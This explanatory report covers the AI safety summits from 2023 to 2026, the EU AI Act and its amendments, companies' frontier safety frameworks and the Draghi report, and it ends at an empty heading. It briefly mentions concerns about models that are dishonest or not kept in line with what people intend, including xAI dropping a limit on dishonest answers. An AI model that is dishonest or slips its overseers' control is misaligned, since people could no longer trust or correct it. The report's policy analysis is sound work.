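# The international AI summits and the European Union's turn from AI regulation to investment, 2023 to 2026

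## What summit declarations, company commitments and the EU's AI Act can require

Governments began to meet regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and their focus moved from the safety of the most advanced models towards investment and use. The European Union (EU) went through a similar change. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the world's first comprehensive law on AI. It then delayed and trimmed parts of the law while announcing large spending plans.

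This history involves declarations that governments endorse at summits, promises that companies make, and EU regulations. Only the regulations are law.

### Declarations, commitments and regulations

A summit declaration is a text that governments endorse at a summit and that creates no legal duty. A typical example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, endorsed by the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, and published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories affirm that AI should be safe, resolve to cooperate on the risks of the most capable models, and encourage developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. No body checks progress or penalises a government that does nothing. The signatories also accept that their approaches "may differ based on national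 circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". With no legal duty attached, joining is easy, and New Zealand did so in October 2024. Six months after Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a similar text, which the Australian Government hosts as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It opens by affirming their "common dedication" to cooperation. A declaration can set an agenda, and the one set at Bletchley was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies based on it.

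A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no regulator can enforce as such. The main example from the summits is the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 companies agreed to in May 2024 and others joined later. ("Frontier AI" is the summits' term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) Outsiders can check whether a company keeps such a promise only as far as the company gives them access. For example, at the earlier Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give that access. This evidence is second-hand and covers only the first six months, but the institute had no legal power to insist. Yoshua Bengio, a leading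 AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul promises in Tech Monitor (2024) as a step forward, and added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

An EU regulation binds companies and public bodies in every member country without national parliaments having to pass it into law. Public authorities check compliance and can demand documents, impose fines and order a product off the market. Companies can challenge them in court. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also publishes guidelines on what the AI Act means and bases its own enforcement on them, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

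### How the EU makes and amends a law

The Commission proposes a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, can each amend the proposal and have to agree on one text. If they do not, the proposal goes to a second reading and then to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side, according to the European Commission's *Adopting EU law*. The first reading has no time limit, but the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) explains that the Council can speed it up by adopting a "general approach", an early indication of its position. In practice, negotiators from the three institutions settle most texts in informal meetings known as trilogues. The AI Act took a little over three years. The Commission published its draft in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council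 adopted a general approach in December 2022, Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, and the formal votes took place in March and May 2024. Changing a law normally means going through the whole procedure again, as the EU did in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission can change some details by a shorter route, the delegated act. For example, it can alter the list of high-risk uses, and the change enters into force unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three.

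### What the AI Act covers

Nathalie Smuha, a law scholar at KU Leuven, describes the Act as product safety legislation at heart (Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*). Makers of AI systems must meet common requirements before selling them, much as makers of toys and medical devices must under older EU laws. Smuha writes that the EU acted because existing law left gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and because it feared that member countries would fill those gaps with 27 different sets of rules. The Act therefore stops national governments from adding their own AI restrictions unless it expressly allows them.

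Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", which develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Lighter duties fall on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system in its work. The Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is located, and to foreign companies when someone uses their system's output in the EU. It does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, or private use by individuals.

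The heaviest response is a ban. In its 2024 form, Article 5 prohibits eight practices:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm;
- exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context;
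- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation;
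- live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

Some of the AI Act's bans have exceptions. Crime prediction stays legal if it supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a criminal activity. Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing persons and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law that permits it and prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine bans, because the 2026 amendments added one on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

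### High-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. The first route applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is such a product itself, and the product already needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. One example is software used as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Only a small part of the Act applies to vehicles, aircraft and some other products, but the EU is to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the technical rules for those sectors.

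Annex III covers stand-alone uses under eight headings, including software that scores exams, ranks job applicants, decides on credit or identifies people remotely. Under Article 6, a listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a human assessment. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

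A company that sells CV-sorting software, for example, must set up a risk management system before the first sale. It has to identify foreseeable risks to applicants, reduce them, test the result against measures fixed beforehand, and repeat this process for as long as the software is in use. Its training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and it must check for biases that could lead to discrimination. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and give customers instructions that state the software's accuracy and known limits. The design must let a person understand the output, overrule it and stop the software. The software must also meet robustness and cybersecurity requirements, and the company needs a quality management system for its own procedures.

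The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For every Annex III heading except biometrics, the provider does this without an outside assessor. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark familiar from other European products, and registers the system. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the system later turns out not to comply, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

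The employer who buys the software has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using it in the workplace. If it has reason to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

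### Transparency duties

The Act requires mainly disclosure for some systems. Under Article 50, providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evident art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties can apply in addition to those for high-risk systems. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited or no risk. A spam filter, for example, carries hardly any new duties.

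### General-purpose models and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for such models. Lawmakers added the rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which helps explain why the rules form a separate chapter with its own supervisor, the AI Office inside the Commission.

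Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model presents systemic risk.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 uses computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about twelve days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting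 the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no such risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold by delegated act as technology changes.

Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and tampering. The Act leaves details such as which tests to run and how much remaining risk is acceptable to a code of practice, which the AI Office was to have ready by May 2025, and eventually to technical standards. Companies that do not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

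Under the EU's AI Act, if the Commission has serious concerns about a model and the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can also make that offer binding by decision. Breaking it would then have legal consequences, unlike breaking the commitments companies made in Seoul.

### Fines and the original calendar

National authorities enforce most of the Act, and the Commission enforces the chapter on general-purpose models. For companies the maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover:

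| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities or assessors | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, national authorities apply the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover would risk at most €140,000. Each member country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, a notable gap because many of the bans and high-risk uses concern the state.

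The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to arrive in stages under Article 113:

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; general provisions, including a duty to train staff who work with AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; supervisory bodies; national penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including Annex III systems, transparency duties and the Commission's fines for model providers |
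| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in Annex I products; general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

The AI Act's bans applied for six months before its fines did, and model providers' duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine them. High-risk systems on the market before August 2026 had to comply only if their design later changed significantly, although those meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. The 2026 amendments have since postponed the high-risk dates, the first of them to 2 December 2027, according to *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

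### Why the high-risk duties depend on standards

The high-risk chapter uses terms that no engineer can test directly. Accuracy must be "appropriate", training data "sufficiently representative" and the remaining risk "acceptable". The makers of the CV-sorting software cannot tell from these words what error rate would pass, or how large a difference between male and female applicants would count as bias.

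This vagueness is deliberate. The European Ombudsman traces it to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which EU product laws state only essential requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these standards from the recognised European standardisation organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for AI, with experts from industry, academia and civil society. Once the Commission has assessed a finished standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof", so an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it.

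A company may ignore the standards, or find that there are none, but its legal duty stays the same. It then has to work out its own methods and defend them without knowing whether an authority will accept them. In some cases it also needs an outside assessor. A provider of biometric systems, for example, can assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute in full. Some product laws in Annex I also let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow all the relevant standards, but the AI Act allows this only if they follow the AI standards as well.

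The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, according to Amirifar and Collot, who work for the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act*, an overview from the Council of the EU, names a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment as the foundations, with more specific standards to supplement them. The organisations were still drafting when *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, described what the standards should contain.

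Part of the difficulty of setting standards for AI is technical. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) notes that AI systems can give different answers to the same input, that they depend on data, and that methods for evaluating them are immature. Experts have to agree on what to measure in a hiring system before they can write a standard for it, whereas a standard for ladders can specify a load and how to apply it.

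Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" as a substitute for standards, with the same legal effect. It can do so only if the standardisation organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if no usable standard is likely within a reasonable time. The 2024 text did not make the start of the high-risk duties conditional on either standards or common specifications. The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 even if the Official Journal had listed no standards by then.

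## The safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 to 2024

Rishi Sunak's government announced the first AI Safety Summit in June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Britain convened it "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Representatives of 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the US and Chinese governments both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the dangers of advanced AI.

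The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK Government published on the first day of the summit, describes particular dangers from general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and from some narrower systems with similarly harmful capabilities. Harm could come from deliberate misuse, or from a failure to keep a model in line with what people intend, in part because nobody fully understands what these models can do. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and thought the matter urgent because AI was changing fast and unpredictably while investment in it accelerated. They gave the companies that build the models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. But they also agreed to consider a "pro-innovation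 and proportionate" approach to regulation, and they listed bias, privacy and fairness among their concerns.

China had a smaller part in the practical work. On the second day, a narrower group discussed how governments and companies could test models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China is not on the list. The same ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration six months later.

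### The safety institutes and their network

Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, the first in the world according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The institute was meant to let the government itself test advanced models and study their safety. The United States announced a similar institute the same week, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department.

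Both institutes depended on companies' consent, and their access could be limited. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google let the UK institute test its Gemini model before release, but only a version trained to be harmless, with its safety filters on. Testers can learn from this how well the safeguards hold, but much less about what the model could do if someone removed them, which is what a government worried about weapons would most want to know.

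In Seoul the leaders of the ten countries and the EU also signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It committed them to launching an international network of publicly backed research bodies whose technical work would be compatible (Institute for the Future of Work, *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*). The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

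Within little more than a year, both institutes and the network had dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit had turned to investment in AI and its use, and put more emphasis on crime and national security. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the job of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All three still work on testing models, so the change is partly one of name, but the US body's added job makes it a rather different partner from the one that signed up in Seoul.

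### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley the UK also commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce a "State of the Science" report on what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, titled *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Nearly a hundred experts contributed, and its advisory panel included nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

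The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and which methods exist to reduce the risks. It makes no policy recommendations, which presumably made it easier for so many governments to take part. It does describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless, but one that waits for firm evidence may act too late.

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026. Its references include several of the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, as well as outside assessments of them. TIME reported that month that the United States had declined to support the report. Researchers write the report, so it can continue without American backing, but most of the companies whose models it describes are based in the US. The Bletchley summit aimed to build a shared understanding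 of the risks among governments, and the second edition has less government support than the first.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The UK and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 organisations signed. Nine were American. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China). Each promised to publish a "safety framework" on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

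A signatory assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must then set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Google already had a threshold for a model "capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" on computer systems. A threshold can refer to a model's capabilities, to an estimate of risk or to the safeguards in place, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. The company must explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. It should also take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate".

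The company also has to set out how it will keep risk below the thresholds. It might change the model's behaviour or protect unreleased weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company may develop or deploy it further only if the company itself judges that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". For example, under the text that the UK Government agreed with the companies, a developer could sell a model capable of guiding an amateur through an attack on a power grid if its safeguards reliably prevented that use, but would otherwise have to hold the model back.

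Companies also promised to assign staff and resources to these commitments and to report publicly on how they carry them out. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but should share more with trusted bodies such as their home government. They must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in checking their work. As *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* points out, a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so. A company that changes its approach must publish an update with its reasons.

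In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Around the time of the Paris summit, the OECD was still surveying experts about thresholds. The existing examples cited in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* are those that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic wrote for themselves.

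### Who published a framework

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK Government added new names to the list of signatories, which now has 20. MLex (2025) noted the growing number of Chinese companies on the list. The two new Chinese signatories were 01.AI and MiniMax, a developer backed by Alibaba and Tencent.

By the end of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, ten of the original 16 had a framework, counting a draft from xAI. The dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), for which Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of these documents that could be found. The names in the last row come from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

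| First framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (17 May 2024) |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic* |
| 3 to 11 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), Cohere |
| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia* |
| None for severe risks | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI*, MiniMax* |

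*Joined after the Seoul summit.

IBM published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. None of the three Chinese signatories has published one, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes. When Zhu completed the collection in September 2026, the number of companies with a framework was still twelve. None of the six original signatories that missed the Paris deadline has published a qualifying framework since.

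### What the grades measure

Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the 16 original signatories against the wording of the promise. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of it, including Meta and xAI, although both had published documents (The Midas Project, 2025). It gave six organisations an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a much more detailed assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The criteria ask for more than the Seoul text did, so a company could score low and still have kept its Seoul commitments.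 The scores also cover only the written frameworks, and a company may do more or less in practice.

The signatories at Seoul had promised to set thresholds whose breach could be assessed, but Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it accepts in terms that outsiders can verify. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. On the promise to stop, most companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate". Some tied their limits to competitors. Meta's threshold, for instance, applied only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so its model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

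Much of the shortfall in the scores looks like a matter of choice, rather than a result of frontier AI being a young field. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks or airlines, and smallest in risk analysis, where suitable methods may not exist yet.

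### The promises that companies loosened

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the best-known change on 24 February 2026. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had required the company to pause development and deployment if a model reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards in place. Version 3.0 drops the pause requirement. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves the most demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by foreign states, to the recommendations.

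Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead of safety rules. Some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

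*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI, compares the company's old and new policies. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that the old pledge already had an escape clause. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had thought a pause unlikely anyway. In exchange, the new policy adds a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the added transparency, and that Anthropic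 largely reports on itself.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, though. Anthropic could now report that the overall risk from the industry is unacceptably high and still release a model, arguing that its own contribution to that risk is small. In Seoul it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep risks below its thresholds. It can avoid literally breaching that promise by rewriting the thresholds, because the commitments let each company set its own.

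In July 2026 a panel for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Its members largely share the institute's concerns. Mistral objected that the grading method penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls.

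Zhu's evidence depends less on anyone's view of AI risk. Zhu traced commitments line by line through twelve framework revisions by seven companies and found 306 substantive changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. That percentage excludes the 173 new commitments companies added, so the frameworks did not simply shrink overall. Claude models helped with the coding and did all the reliability checks, and there was no second human coder. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

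Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for its high-risk category. The new rule is weaker but close to what the Seoul text allows, since Meta still requires safeguards that bring the risk back down. xAI dropped a numerical limit on its model's rate of dishonest answers in a standard test. Microsoft now reviews its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six, to match its regulatory obligations.

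The signatories could change their approach but had promised to explain the changes publicly. xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026 and explained none of the revisions. For the other six companies, Zhu checked whether a reader of the company's own announcement or change log would learn of each change and its direction. The reader would miss one or both for 64% of the changes, including new commitments. If a mention of the general subject is enough, the figure falls to 30%. On the stricter standard, the reader would miss 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements. Google DeepMind, for example, told readers that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, while removing the figure of a twofold speed-up from the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

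Stelling and colleagues praise Anthropic's version 3.0 for its extensive public reasoning. Zhu's count is consistent with that praise. Anthropic explained the end of the pause at length, but a reader of the announcement could exactly identify only 28 of the revision's 86 substantive changes.

### How much the summits caused

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) acknowledges, so the commitments made there cannot have produced those three. Anthropic's came out six weeks before the Bletchley summit. The UK had encouraged companies to publish safety policies in the run-up to Bletchley, so ministers may have had some influence on the timing. Anthropic credits its own example, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. The dates fit this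 account, though Anthropic has an interest in it. The UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, allowed for earlier frameworks by saying that companies would publish theirs "where they have not done so already".

The evidence that the Seoul summit led companies to publish frameworks is much stronger for the other companies. In May 2024 *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* found no company outside those three that had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine months later six companies published frameworks within nine days, just before or during the Paris summit. Companies that were only imitating Anthropic would be unlikely to publish so close together. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models might eventually have pushed some of them to write a framework, but it was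 not due until May 2025. The Seoul deadline very probably determined when these six published, and perhaps whether some of them published at all.

The summit had less influence on what the frameworks contain. The Seoul text took its central idea, thresholds with safeguards attached, from the three existing policies, and the deadline led companies that had nothing similar to adopt it. Some of these newcomers compared well with the earlier companies. On risk governance, Stelling and colleagues scored G42 at 38%, OpenAI at 35% and Google DeepMind at 12%. But the deadline could work only once. After February 2025 the companies had no further date to meet and no outside body to satisfy, and the three that had written the first frameworks were among those that loosened their promises to pause.

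Legislators have since taken up the idea. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish one, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

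## The argument that regulation holds Europe back, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, less than three weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, the governments of France, Germany and Italy came out against binding EU rules for foundation models, as the general-purpose models that had worried summit participants were then usually called. The AI Act was in its final weeks of negotiation, and the three governments feared that such rules would hurt the few European companies trying to catch up with American ones. Within a year their objection had grown into an argument about the whole European economy, and EU leaders were calling for a "simplification revolution".

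### The dispute over foundation models

In a joint paper, the three governments supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They argued that the AI Act should regulate the application of AI "and not the technology as such". Under this approach, a bank that used a model to score loan applicants would have duties under the Act, while the company that built the model would only follow a code.

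Agence Europe reported that under the code, developers would publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would write guidelines, and companies would get some leeway on sanctions. This is fairly close to what 16 companies promised in Seoul six months later. Its main weakness is that the bank often cannot fix a fault in a model it rents, or even see what data went into it. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that without rules for foundation models, a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure".

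The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies, and thought the change could jeopardise the entire Act. The best known of these companies were Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall.

The deal of 9 December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added further ones for models with systemic risk, so the three governments lost on the main point. But they got a code of practice that developers could use to comply, and lighter duties for most open-source models, the kind Mistral was known for.

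### Draghi's diagnosis

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, made a much wider case in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked for the report in September 2023, according to the Commission's web page for the report. It came out in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force.

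Draghi starts with Europe's slow growth. At 2015 prices, the gap between EU and US output widened from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023, partly because the American population grew faster. The gap in output per person, adjusted for differences in prices, grew only from 31% to 34%. That gap is still large, and Draghi attributes about 70% of it to lower productivity. Output per hour in the EU rose from 22% of the US level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, and has since fallen below 80%.

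Most of the difference in productivity growth between the US and the EU comes from the main computing and communications sectors. Outside those sectors, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the US and 0.6% in a group of ten EU countries between 2000 and 2019. Draghi thinks the difference may be close to zero when all 27 EU countries are included. He argues that Europe missed the first digital revolution in the mid-1990s and could now miss the next one. About 70% of foundation models since 2017 came from the US, and only 11% of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75% by 2030.

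The report's best-known figure is its estimate that Europe needs at least €750 to €800 billion a year in extra investment. That is 4.4% to 4.7% of the EU's 2023 output, compared with 1% to 2% a year for the Marshall Plan after the Second World War. The sum covers decarbonisation and defence as well as digital technology, so it is not an estimate of what Europe should spend on AI. Private investors have historically supplied about four-fifths of productive investment in the EU. Draghi doubts they would do so on this scale without public support, and recommends that the EU borrow jointly for some projects.

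### What Draghi says about the AI Act and the GDPR

Regulation is one of several barriers that Draghi lists. He counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, and says many of the laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent harm that may never occur. His example is the AI Act's extra duties for models above a computing threshold, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". Lawmakers meant the threshold to catch the most advanced models, so the objection is incomplete without an estimate of whether the extra duties are worth their cost, which Draghi does not give.

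Draghi argues that differences in how EU countries apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, make it hard for companies that train AI models to assemble large data sets across borders. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and should be the same throughout the EU, but it lets national governments set their own rules in 15 areas. For example, the age at which children can consent to the use of their data ranges from 13 to 16. Some governments also add requirements of their own, a practice known as "gold-plating". Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities.

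Part B of *The future of European competitiveness* calls the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable" but warns that their complexity and overlaps could shut European companies out of early AI innovations. Draghi sees an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that favour investment. He does not propose repealing either law. He recommends simpler rules, especially for small companies, uniform enforcement of the GDPR, and a review of the main AI laws every three years or so. He also wants national "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, to work the same way across the EU.

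### The Letta report and the Budapest Declaration

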